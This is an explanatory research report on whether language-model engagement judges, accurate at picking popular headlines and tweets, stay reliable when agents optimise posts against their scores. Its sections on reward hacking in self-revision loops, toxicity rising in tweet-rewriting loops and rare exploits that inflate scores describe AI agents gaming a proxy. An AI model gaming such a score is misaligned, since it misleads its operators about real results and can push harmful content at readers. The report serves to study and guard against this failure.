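# Whether accuracy on natural posts validates a language-model engagement judge under optimisation pressure

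## What is an engagement judge, and how do agents optimise against it?

An engagement judge is a language model that scores or ranks posts, headlines or adverts by their likely engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, shares and other reader responses that a platform can count. Publishers have long measured engagement with randomised tests, in which a site shows different visitors different headlines for the same article and compares the click rates. Because a judge doesn't need the real visitors or the time that these tests require, it is an obvious source of feedback for an AI agent. Here, an agent is a language model that writes a post, gets feedback and writes again with no person in between.

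The agent writes a post on a given topic, and the judge scores it or picks the better of two posts. The result determines what the agent writes next or which of its drafts is kept, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the posts usually score well above the first draft, but real readers may not engage with them more.

Judges differ in where their predictions come from. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, call a judge "asked" when they only prompt a model for a prediction, for example by asking it to imagine scrolling through a feed and choose which of two headlines for the same article it would click. They call a judge "grounded" when they fine-tune the model (continue its training) on records of what audiences did. A common variant of the asked judge is the simulated audience, in which the model answers many times as different readers,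 each with a short invented biography, and the answers are counted as votes.

Researchers check a judge by testing whether it can identify the more popular posts in a set whose engagement is already on record. Jung and An used headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In one example pair, 1.20% of the people shown a headline about a superhero with a mental illness clicked on it, compared with 0.27% for a headline asking why nobody calls Batman crazy. Two asked judges chose the Batman headline, and the grounded judge chose the winner. A judge's pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the post that got more engagement, and random guessing would score 50%. On 2,892 such pairs, the same small model scored 53.7% when asked and 86.5% when grounded. These headlines are natural posts, meaning that people wrote them for readers and no judge influenced the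 wording.

### Three ways to apply pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure selects or trains content to raise the judge's score. The simplest procedure to set up is revision over several rounds, in which the agent sees its last post, perhaps with a score and written criticism, and rewrites it. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) don't change, so the agent keeps what it learns about the judge only for that conversation. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used this procedure on college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One model acted as both author and judge, giving comments and marks from 1 to 10 over five rounds. The pressure from revision depends on the number of rounds and on how much the feedback reveals about the judge. No simple formula sets an upper limit on it, because each round starts from the result of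 the last.

Best-of-n selection is easier to measure. The agent writes n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two candidates tie, the winner's percentile among the agent's usual scores averages 100n/(n+1), which is the 80th percentile for four candidates and about the 94th for sixteen. Selection can also make a strange post at most n times as likely as it would be in a single draft, because the chance that any particular post appears among n candidates is at most n times its chance of appearing in one.

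The standard measure of movement away from the unaided agent is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected post, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the selection made it, then average over the selected posts. For best-of-n the usual formula is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0.64 for four drafts, 1.84 for sixteen and 3.17 for sixty-four, in natural-log units. The cost multiplies while the movement only adds up. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains an example in which the gap between the formula and the true divergence grows without limit. So the numbers above say how far selection can move the posts at most.

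Fine-tuning on winning posts trains the agent to write in the style the judge prefers, even when the judge is no longer present. In the social-media experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a model reads a news article and writes two candidate posts. Twenty simulated readers say which they prefer. The researchers discard the losing post and train the model to make the majority's choice more likely, passing once over training data drawn from 1,024 articles.

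Training on these pairs does not necessarily apply more pressure than best-of-n. A model that learned to reproduce the winners exactly would have moved no further than best-of-2, about 0.19 on the scale above. The pressure builds over repeated rounds, because each round selects from drafts written by the newly trained model. Posts that the original model would hardly ever have written can then become routine.

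Reinforcement learning takes this furthest: the model writes, a scorer marks the result, the training procedure adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats many times over. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a system at Meta. They first trained a reward model, a model whose score then serves to train another model, on pairs of adverts that differed only in their text, marking which had the higher click rate. They then trained the advert writer to maximise

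score − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × (length)

where drift is again a KL divergence and β and α set the size of the two penalties. The length penalty is there because the model otherwise tended to write adverts that were too long. Engineers who work at this end of the range evidently do not let the score run free. Meta's chat-model team went as far as a cap on how often its reward model may prefer a new version to the old one, after a version that went well past the usual range lost engagement depth, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel*.

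### One loop in detail

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example with tweets. It tests a safeguard, but the runs without the safeguard show the loop on its own. An agent writes a tweet on a given topic, then repeatedly receives its own tweet back with an instruction to revise it for more engagement. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2026, scores the tweets for engagement, and the Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scores each tweet for toxicity.

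For every run Wan and colleagues asked whether toxicity tended to rise from round to round. They took every pair of rounds and counted the pairs in which the later tweet was more toxic (C) and those in which it was less toxic (D). Kendall's rank correlation is then

κ = (C − D) / (½ n(n − 1))

where n is the number of rounds. Suppose four successive tweets have toxicity 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15. Five of the six pairs go up and one goes down, so κ is 4/6, or 0.67. The "toxicity growth rate" is the share of runs in which κ is above zero. The safeguard has the agent list safety constraints before it starts, breed new tweets from several drafts and leave the final choice to another model, GPT-4o.

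| Agent | Runs with growing toxicity, no safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 52.6% |

If toxicity changed at random, it would grow in about half the runs. GPT-3.5's 54.5% is close to that, although its average κ was still significantly above zero (p = 0.004). The other three agents are clearly above half. The measure counts a slight upward trend the same as a steep one, so the 85% figure measures only how often toxicity grew, not how toxic the tweets became or how they would affect a reader.

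In these main runs, the agent works from its previous tweet and the instruction to be more engaging. Wan and colleagues describe no step in which it receives GPT-3.5's score, so it is optimising against its own idea of engagement, and the judge only measures the result. The judge's choices affect later tweets only in a competitive variant. In each of its ten rounds, four copies of the agent each write a tweet, GPT-3.5 compares the tweets in pairs, and the winner becomes the common starting point for the next round. Toxicity grew in 50.0% of these runs for GPT-3.5 and 68.9% for GPT-4, slightly less often than without the judge's selection. The two designs differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the judge's choices drove the toxicity.

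The more basic gap is that *LCO* does not test GPT-3.5 as a judge of engagement, either against human annotators or against the likes or shares of real tweets. The appendix validates only GPT-4o as a judge of whether an agent's action is safe, reporting that it agreed with human annotators in 92.5% of cases. Yet one of Wan and colleagues' main conclusions, that their safeguard reduces toxicity without sacrificing engagement, relies on the GPT-3.5 scores, which kept rising with the safeguard on. Without a test of those scores, we don't know whether real engagement would have risen too.

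### Two claims about the same judge

If Wan and colleagues had run the missing test, and GPT-3.5 had done well at picking the more popular of two ordinary tweets, that would have supported the claim that the judge predicts engagement on posts like those in the test. The tweet loop also requires the judge to track engagement on posts that an agent wrote to raise the judge's score. The rest of this report examines whether evidence for the claim about ordinary posts also supports the claim about optimised ones.

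The reason for doubt is distribution shift, which means that the mix of posts the judge scores in use differs from the mix in the test. For example, the posts in use may be shorter, angrier or more likely to end in a question. Accuracy is an average over the test posts, so it can change when the mix changes, even if the judge stays the same.

Suppose a judge overrates headlines with a question mark. Jung and An found this fault in an 8B model they asked to judge headlines, which favoured question headlines although readers clicked on them less. If 2 natural headlines in 100 have a question mark, the fault barely affects the judge's accuracy. But if an agent writes for this judge until all its headlines end in a question mark, the same fault affects every headline.

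Using the judge changes the mix of posts it has to score, whereas in many applications the mix drifts for outside reasons, such as a new season or a new audience. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on predictors that change the data they have to predict. One of its examples is a model that forecasts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home. Once families learn this, they can buy books, which raises the forecast whether or not anyone opens them. The survey uses D_init for the original distribution and D(θ) for the distribution that appears once people start using model θ. A test before deployment measures the model's error on D_init, but the model's users face its error on D(θ). For an engagement judge, D_init is the archive of natural posts and D(θ) is whatever the agent writes after optimising against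 the score.

A judge might still be right about optimised posts for the same reasons that it was right about natural ones. Jung and An, who tested their grounded judge on natural headlines with unusual care, suggest that such a model could serve as a reward model for generated content, but they describe this use as "untested".

Pan and colleagues found that a judge can agree with human graders on original texts and still diverge from them under optimisation, though they tested essay quality rather than engagement and used models from 2023. The GPT-3.5 judge marked the original, human-written essays much as human graders did. Over five rounds of revision, its marks rose while the human marks stalled and finally dipped. When GPT-4 both judged and revised the essays, the gap was smaller, and human marks rose again in the later rounds.

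Pan and colleagues also had the same GPT-3.5 model mark each essay on its own, without the history of earlier drafts and comments. Those marks stayed close to the human ones throughout. Before the first revision, neither the judge inside the loop nor the one outside it had any history to see, so a test on the original essays could not have shown which would later become inaccurate.

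## How accurate are judges on natural posts and headlines?

The most reliable evidence concerns headlines, because Upworthy tested thousands of them on randomly assigned visitors and the results are now public. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015. Upworthy's writers made several previews of each article, with different headlines, images or both. The site showed these previews about 538 million times and recorded 8.2 million clicks, a click rate of roughly 1.5%.

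Every headline in an experiment is for the same article on the same site, so if two previews also share an image, a difference in their click rates must come from the headline or from chance. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a plan for a study of the same archive, gives this control for author, content and context as a reason for using the archive.

The Upworthy archive also has faults. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) report in *Author Correction* that a web cache probably served only one preview at a time between June 2013 and January 2014. This may have spoiled the random assignment in 22% of the experiments, and they advise researchers to leave that period out, as Jung and An did. Upworthy's editors also watched the results come in and stopped a test when they were satisfied, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead. The clicks come from visitors to Upworthy's own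 site, so they don't measure how a headline did in a social-media feed.

### Asked and grounded judges on the same headlines

Jung and An trained their grounded judges on tests from before October 2014 and compared all judges on later tests. The table shows each judge's pair accuracy on the same 2,892 pairs. Qwen3-8B is an openly available model with eight billion weights, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are commercial models from Anthropic.

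| Judge | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked, with ten similar solved pairs in the prompt | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on click results | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, grounded | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, grounded in each headline's share of the clicks | 86.5% |
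| Qwen3-8B, grounded in counts of impressions and clicks | 87.4% |

Training on what readers did mattered more than model size. The grounded model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat Opus by 11 points. Even the simple classifier, which represents each headline's meaning as a list of numbers and fits one weight to each, scored slightly higher than Opus. Opus improved little when Jung and An let it reason at length and took the majority of five votes. It then reached 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs, level with the classifier.

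Opus and the other asked judge both preferred the losing Batman headline in the superhero pair. Jung and An chose this pair because it is the shortest in which both asked judges were wrong, the grounded model was right and only the losing headline had a question mark. It therefore illustrates one kind of failure and is not typical.

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024), an earlier study of the same archive, found a similar gap. GPT-4 was 57% accurate with no examples in the prompt and 60–65% accurate with them, while a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters was 83% accurate. Judges that aren't fine-tuned have probably improved since then, although the two studies used different sets of pairs.

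Because the archive is public, a model may have seen the headlines during its original training. Jung and An gave Qwen3-8B the first half of each of 600 test headlines, and it completed only one word for word. They did not run this check on the Claude models, and their prompt told those models that the headlines came from Upworthy. If memory helped Opus, its 72.1% accuracy overstates how well it would judge headlines it had not seen.

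They also tested whether a grounded judge copes with unfamiliar kinds of headline. When they retrained one version of the 8B model without any pairs that contained a question mark, its accuracy on such pairs did not change. Removing headlines with digits lowered its accuracy by 2 points, which is within the margin of error, and training it only on tests from before late June 2013 lowered its accuracy on headlines from 2015 by about 4 points. These results are encouraging about distribution shift, but editors had still written the unfamiliar headlines for readers.

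### What pair accuracy leaves out

Ye and colleagues formed 140,655 pairs of headlines from Upworthy's headline tests and found a statistically significant difference in click rate in only 28% of them. In one test, a headline about New York's water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions, one about helping to keep the state free of fracking got 19 from 2,639, and one about Yoko Ono got 34 from 2,734. Only the water supply and Yoko Ono headlines differ significantly.

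Jung and An took at most one pair from each experiment, the one with the clearest difference, and only if that difference was statistically significant. A third of the test experiments had no such pair, so pair accuracy excludes them. The grounded 0.6B model's accuracy fell from 87.1% on the pairs with the widest gaps in click rate to 79.8% on those with the narrowest, and Opus's fell from 77.5% to 67.3%. Even the narrowest gaps were significant, and an agent that repeatedly revises one post will often have to choose between drafts that differ by less.

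How often a judge finds the best headline in a whole set is a better guide to its performance in best-of-n selection than its pair accuracy. The test sets averaged about 4.3 headlines, and a random guess would find the winner 25.1% of the time. The two grounded 8B models found it 46.1% and 47.0% of the time, far less often than their pair accuracy might suggest. A judge with an 87% chance of ranking the true winner above each of three rivals would pick the winner about 66% of the time (0.87³) if the three comparisons were independent, and more often if its mistakes tended to occur together. The models fall short of this because the chosen pairs are much easier than the comparisons that decide which headline comes first.

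Some of the judge's misses are due to chance in the click counts. A typical headline had about 3,100 impressions and a click rate of about 1%, or about 31 clicks, and chance alone moves such a count by five or six either way. The headline with the most recorded clicks is therefore often not the one readers would prefer in a longer test, so even a perfect judge would miss some recorded winners.

Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, reduced this noise by keeping only the 190 of 1,695 sets in which one headline had significantly beaten every other. Two prompted models scored each headline thirty times for how likely a reader was to click, answering either as a generic reader or as a panel of ten demographically different personas.

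| Judge | Picked the best headline, generic reader | Picked the best headline, ten personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 54.8% | 39.1% |

These figures are not comparable with Jung and An's 47%, because every set here has a clear winner. The two columns are comparable with each other, since both used the same headlines and the same number of scores, and they show that the personas made the judge worse on these headlines. That is a reason for caution about simulated audiences such as the twenty readers in El and Zou's experiment, though Maiorano tested only one panel. In a supplementary comparison on about 600 sets of Reddit titles, the panel picked the best title more often than the generic reader (40.3% against 30.2%), but neither ranked the full sets measurably better than chance.

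As the generic reader, Gemini gave every headline the same average score in 51 of 188 sets, so its scores could not be used to choose a headline from those sets.

An optimiser can still do well if it misses the best headline but picks a close second. Maiorano therefore also measured where the chosen headline's click rate fell between the worst in the set (0) and the best (1). GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 as a generic reader and 0.47 as a panel. By this measure, asking the model was useful on sets with a clear winner, but it still missed a good part of the possible gain.

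### Preferences that point the wrong way

Two judges with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistake. Random errors make a judge's picks less reliable without favouring any style, but a consistent bias towards one feature, such as the asked 8B model's bias towards question marks, can steer an agent towards that feature.

Jung and An looked for such biases by correlating each headline feature with winning the pair, first using the real clicks and then using each judge's picks. A negative correlation means headlines with the feature tended to lose.

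| Feature | Real clicks | Qwen3-8B, asked | Opus 5.5, asked | Qwen3-8B, grounded in click shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | −0.174 | +0.075 | −0.072 | −0.176 |
| First person ("I", "me", "my") | +0.109 | +0.048 | +0.064 | +0.117 |
| Digit | +0.111 | +0.070 | +0.121 | +0.124 |
| Length in words | +0.118 | +0.151 | +0.171 | +0.160 |
| Negation | +0.035 | −0.054 | +0.002 | +0.057 |

Random errors can shrink a correlation towards zero but can't reverse it, so the prompted 8B model's positive correlation for question marks reflects a real preference. The prompt's wording doesn't explain it either, because the same model still favoured question headlines when Jung and An asked which headline had the higher click rate. Its bias against negation disappeared with that wording. Negation's effect on real clicks is also too small to distinguish from zero, so question marks are the clearest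 case where the model's correlation has the wrong sign.

Opus penalised question marks, which was the right direction, but less than half as strongly as it should have. Some weakening is normal for a judge that is right only 72% of the time, so Jung and An added random errors to their simple classifier until it was no more accurate than Opus. Even after this adjustment, Opus penalised question marks too little. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examined 417 Upworthy tests that compared a question headline with a non-question headline. A model's raw answers recovered 39% of the effect on real readers.

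An ordinary accuracy check, even one broken down by type of headline, would have missed that Opus rated questions too highly. Opus was right on 72.0% of the 725 pairs in which at least one headline had a question mark, almost exactly its overall accuracy. Other cues in those headlines apparently made up for the error, but an agent that keeps adding question marks has no reason to preserve those cues.

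The grounded model's picks closely matched real clicks on question marks but favoured long headlines more strongly than the clicks did. That can happen without bias, because a judge that uses a cue consistently will show a stronger preference for it than readers whose clicks are noisy. Still, the data are not enough to determine whether continuing to lengthen a headline would keep increasing clicks.

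### Likes, news clicks and watch time

How much grounding helped depended on the kind of engagement. Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other records of audience behaviour. Sonnet was the asked judge, and Qwen3-8B, retrained on each record, was the grounded one. The first row below repeats the headline result for Opus.

| Response to predict | Random guess | Asked | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
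| Headline clicks | 50% | 72.1% | 86.5% |
| Likes per view on short videos, from title, category and a description of the frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |
| News clicks, with the reader's past clicks | about 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Watch time on short videos, from captions | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |

For video likes, the judges classified each video as being in the top or bottom quarter of the platform by likes per view. With frame descriptions, the grounded judge led the asked judge by 20 points on 200 new videos. The evidence is weaker when the grounded judge had only the title and category. It scored 71.8% on the first set of videos, but a model given only each video's length scored 68.6%, so differences in length may explain most of the grounded judge's lead there.

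In the news test, the judges had to pick which of up to five articles a particular reader had clicked. Seeing the reader's past clicks raised both judges' accuracy by about 9 points, and the grounded judge was no more accurate than the other on 3,000 new cases. On watch time, both judges' accuracy was close to chance. A caption contains little of the information needed to predict whether someone will keep watching a video, and training a judge on more captions does not supply the rest. A judge's accuracy on headline clicks is therefore not a safe measure of how well it predicts engagement in general.

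### Posts on social media

Counts of likes and shares are harder to learn from than Upworthy's clicks because they depend on more than the text. Large accounts collect more likes whatever they post. *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram* (2026) tries to explain engagement by each post's features rather than by account size, but posts from the same account appear in both its training and test data, so a model may still learn something about the account. Early posts also have more time to gather votes, and a platform's ranking system shows some posts to more people because it predicts they will do well. A judge trained on such counts may learn to predict the ranking system's choices as much as the readers'.

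Researchers try to remove these influences by comparing similar posts. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) introduces PersuasionBench, a benchmark built from the tweets of about 10,000 company accounts. It pairs tweets from the same account that were posted within 45 days of each other, have similar content and differ widely in likes. GPT-4o picked the more popular tweet in about 57% of pairs with no examples in the prompt, and in 60–62% with ten. A 13-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on tweets and their likes reached 77–81%, even for companies and periods that were not in its training data.

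GPT-3.5, which Wan and colleagues used to score tweets in *LCO*, was right on 44–47% of these pairs without examples and on 50–52% with five examples. Ye and colleagues also found it no better than chance on headlines. Neither test used the same prompt or the same kind of tweets as *LCO*, but both make it less likely that the rising GPT-3.5 scores in that paper reflected rising engagement.

Matching tweets this way is weaker than assigning them at random, because within 45 days the news can change, and so can the number of people who see an account's tweets. Singh and colleagues found, though, that the time between two tweets was not significantly related to the difference in likes.

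Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used tighter controls in *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing*, which studies the titles that Reddit users give to YouTube videos. For their prediction test, they paired posts that appeared in the same Reddit community within six minutes of each other. In one group of pairs, the linked videos were also in the same category and had similar view counts. GPT-4o was right on 59.9% of these pairs, and a small fine-tuned language model was right on 73.4%.

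Two rules that ignore the title did nearly as well as GPT-4o. Choosing the earlier post was right 58.0% of the time, and choosing the post with the more-viewed video was right 57.5% of the time, so the controls evidently didn't remove all the influence of timing and the video's popularity. The videos could also differ in subject. Because titles reveal the subject, the fine-tuned model may partly have learned which wrestlers or bands a community likes, and an agent with a fixed topic can't use that knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that question marks were less common in the more popular titles (2.4%) than in the less popular ones (3.5%), which agrees with the Upworthy data.

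Prompted models don't improve much when they work from explicit rules. In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge pairs of headlines and pairs of tweets, and its accuracy was 61.2% on headlines and 63.5% on tweets. They then had it write rules from examples, such as one that surprising outcomes provoke curiosity, and used a statistical model to weigh the rules. Accuracy rose to 67.0% on headlines and 65.7% on tweets. The rules it wrote evidently captured only a small part of what a model can learn about popular posts from fine-tuning on thousands of results.

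People may not be much better at predicting engagement. Singh and colleagues obtained records of more than 1,000 adverts on which a large company's marketers had spent over 10 million dollars. An advert's budget had no significant correlation with its impressions, clicks, cost per click or cost per purchase. Budgets depend on more than expected success, so this is only indirect evidence of how well marketers predict it.

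Simulating an audience is harder because it requires predicting how individuals react. In *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?*, Qiu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) took 3,990 reactions to popular tweets about COVID-19 vaccination and asked models whether each user had retweeted the post, quoted it or written a new post on the subject. Random guessing would score 33%. Three language models scored 33–35% from the tweet alone and 42–53% with the user's profile, while a small model trained on such reactions reached 57%. Without the profile, the language models predicted "quote" far too often. Every user in the data had reacted in some way, so the study did not test whether models can predict if a reader will respond at all, which matters most for an engagement judge.

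## Why can an accurate judge fail once its score is maximised?

Whether a judge is a good target for an agent depends on what kind of mistakes it makes. A judge that is almost always right can be a bad target, and one that is wrong about one pair in three can still be a good one. A small worked example covers both cases.

### When the judge's errors are pure noise

Let U be a post's real engagement, on a scale where the average natural post has 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose that U follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the judge's score is

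J = U + E

where E is an error, also normal and independent of U. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model and give the correlation between score and goal as r = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means ε² = 3, so three quarters of the variation in the scores is noise.

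Now take two random posts. The difference in their scores and the difference in their engagement also have correlation r, and two such normal quantities have the same sign with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.5, this pair accuracy is 66.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.1% on Jung and An's headlines, but those pairs had a clear winner, and the imaginary judge would also score above 66.7% on such pairs.

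Suppose an agent writes 100 posts and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the judge's score J has a standard deviation of 2, so the chosen post scores about 5.0. Its real engagement averages 1.25, so the score overstates the gain fourfold.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Selecting posts by score favours both good real engagement and errors that raise the score, so a post with a very high score usually has both. On average U equals r²J, which here is a quarter of the score. Dividing all the judge's scores by four would correct the overstatement on average without changing which posts it chooses.

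The agent still gains from the selection. A post at 1.25 does better than about 89% of natural posts. A perfect judge would have found one at 2.51, so this judge achieves half the possible gain, and this is true at every n. The real gain keeps growing with more candidates, but more and more slowly, from 0.77 for 10 candidates to 1.25 for 100 and 1.62 for 1,000. If real judges made only errors like these, optimisation would be worthwhile at any accuracy above 50%.

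That conclusion survives some dependence between the error and real engagement. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two correlate, as they would if a judge exaggerated the success of popular posts. Write a for the variance of U, b for the variance of E and c for their covariance. The real share of a high score is then

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They state this for a > b, which the worked example violates, but the formula doesn't need that condition for normal variables. The share is positive whenever a + c is positive, and a + c is the covariance between the judge's score and real engagement. So if the variables are jointly normal, a judge that beats 50% on random pairs will also raise real engagement when an agent maximises its score.

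The judge becomes less informative among the posts it scores highest. In the worked example, the correlation falls from 0.5 over all posts to 0.18 within the top 1% by score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart because engagement still rises as the score is maximised. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A researcher who retested the judge only on its top-scoring posts would find it nearly useless, even though selecting those posts had worked.

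### Adding a rare exploit

An exploit is a feature of content that raises the judge's score without raising real engagement to match. Suppose no natural post contains an exploit, but 1% of the agent's candidates do. Suppose also that these candidates always get the highest score, but their real engagement is −1, which is worse than about 84% of natural posts. Nothing else in the example changes.

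With probability 0.99ⁿ a batch of n candidates contains no exploit, and the selection works as before. Otherwise the judge picks the exploit. The expected real engagement of the chosen post is therefore

0.99ⁿ × r × m(n) − (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

where m(n) is the average largest value among n standard normal draws.

| Candidates (n) | Score of the chosen post, no exploit | Real engagement, no exploit | Chance that an exploit wins | Real engagement, with exploits |
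|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.51 | 3.9% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 9.6% | 0.60 |
| 13 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 12.2% | 0.61 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 1.02 | 26.0% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 63.4% | −0.18 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.62 | nearly 100% | −1.00 |

Real engagement peaks when the post is chosen from 13 candidates. With more candidates, raising the judge's score lowers real engagement, which is called over-optimisation. By about 80 candidates, the chosen post does no better than an average natural one. The judge's score keeps rising throughout, so the decline can't be detected from the score alone.

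Accuracy on natural posts is 66.7% in every row because natural posts don't contain the exploit. Testing the judge on the agent's own unselected drafts would hardly help. Only about 2 in 100 random pairs of drafts include an exploit, so accuracy would drop to 65.7%. On a test of 2,892 pairs, the same size as Jung and An's test, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a researcher could easily attribute the drop to chance.

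A more accurate judge still fails, but only when there are more candidates. With r = 0.9, pair accuracy on natural posts is 85.6%, and the chosen post's real engagement falls from 1.16 with 10 candidates to 0.19 with 100 and −0.53 with 200.

These results depend on how bad the exploit is and how common it is. If exploit posts had average engagement instead of −1, best-of-100 would still gain 0.46, and further selection would waste effort without doing harm. If only one candidate in 10,000 had the exploit, best-of-100 would pick an exploit post about 1% of the time.

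Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* a general version of the point about rarity, for outcomes that lie within a fixed range. If two judges' scores relate to real value in the same way except in the top share δ of candidates, their best-of-n results can differ by at most nδ times the range. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores can therefore change the result by at most 2% of the range at n = 2, but it can decide the result at n = 100, so a trial with few candidates can't rule out a fault that appears with many.

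*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through a case with five possible outputs, which makes exact calculation easy.

| Output | How often the model writes it | Real value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score is nearly right for a, b and c, and far too high for the two rare outputs. In random pairs of different outputs drawn at these rates, the score picks the better one 94% of the time. The average real value starts at 0.31 with no selection, rises to 0.68 at n = 8, drops to 0.29 at n = 100 and ends at 0.10, when e is selected every time. Selecting by this score can therefore give a worse result than not selecting, even though the score is 94% accurate on pairs of the model's own unselected outputs.

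Best-of-n can only pick an exploit that appears among its candidates, whereas training can make a rare exploit common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three outputs. The score ranks the two common outputs correctly but is highest for the third, which the starting model writes 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning multiplies each output's probability by exp(score/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. As λ shrinks, the third output comes to dominate.

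### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with a goal, and gives a simple model of each. It doesn't prove when a failure will occur or estimate how common each kind is.

Regressional Goodhart is the shrinkage in the first worked example. Selecting for a high score also selects for chance errors that raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this affects every inexact measure. Alone, it makes the judge overestimate the engagement that the selected posts will get, but choosing the posts with the highest scores is still sound.

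Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes posts into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the exploit. The judge may have learned a simplified rule that is accurate only for ordinary posts. For example, a judge that learned "longer is better" from Upworthy's headlines could be badly wrong about a sixty-word headline. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, so that even a judge that understands ordinary posts perfectly goes wrong.

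Causal Goodhart occurs when an agent changes a feature that correlates with success but doesn't cause it. Suppose tweets about major news get many likes and often contain the word "breaking". A judge can use the word to predict likes quite accurately on natural tweets. But an agent can then raise a tweet's score by adding "breaking", even if the tweet contains no news to attract likes. This risk is greater for judges trained on observed likes than for those trained on randomised headline tests.

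Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the payment. An agent rewarded according to the judge's score is in the same position as those breeders. Training on the score is enough to make it produce whatever scores well, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

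Best-of-n selection from an unmodified agent's drafts mostly risks the first two failures. Training and revision with feedback make the others more likely, because the agent's writing then changes in response to the judge.

### How common large errors are

The worked example assumed an exploit, but a smooth distribution of errors can produce the same decline if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. If the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary. So if a judge's errors are heavy-tailed and real engagement is not, the posts with the very highest scores are mostly ordinary posts with huge errors.

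Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about training with a KL penalty. If the score's error is light-tailed and independent of real value, and real value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises real value without limit. But if errors make the score heavy-tailed, there are models with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, whose real value is no better than the starting model's.

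The second proof gives a small probability, c/t, to outputs that score above some threshold t. Because each of these outputs scores more than t, together they add at least c to the average score. As t grows, the probability shrinks, and for a heavy-tailed score the KL divergence shrinks to zero as well. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them. They also prove a similar contrast for a rule that is closer to best-of-n and keeps only outputs that score above a rising threshold. That proof requires independent errors.

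El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a high correlation between a measure and a goal gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. In one of their cases, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error follows a power law (a standard heavy-tailed distribution), and the correlation is above 0.9999. As selection becomes stricter, the goal first improves, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its level without selection. For errors of this sort, they suggest that keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation, can be counterproductive. That share is about half at r = 0.9 and 14% at r = 0.99. These limits don't apply to normally distributed errors, where stricter selection keeps helping.

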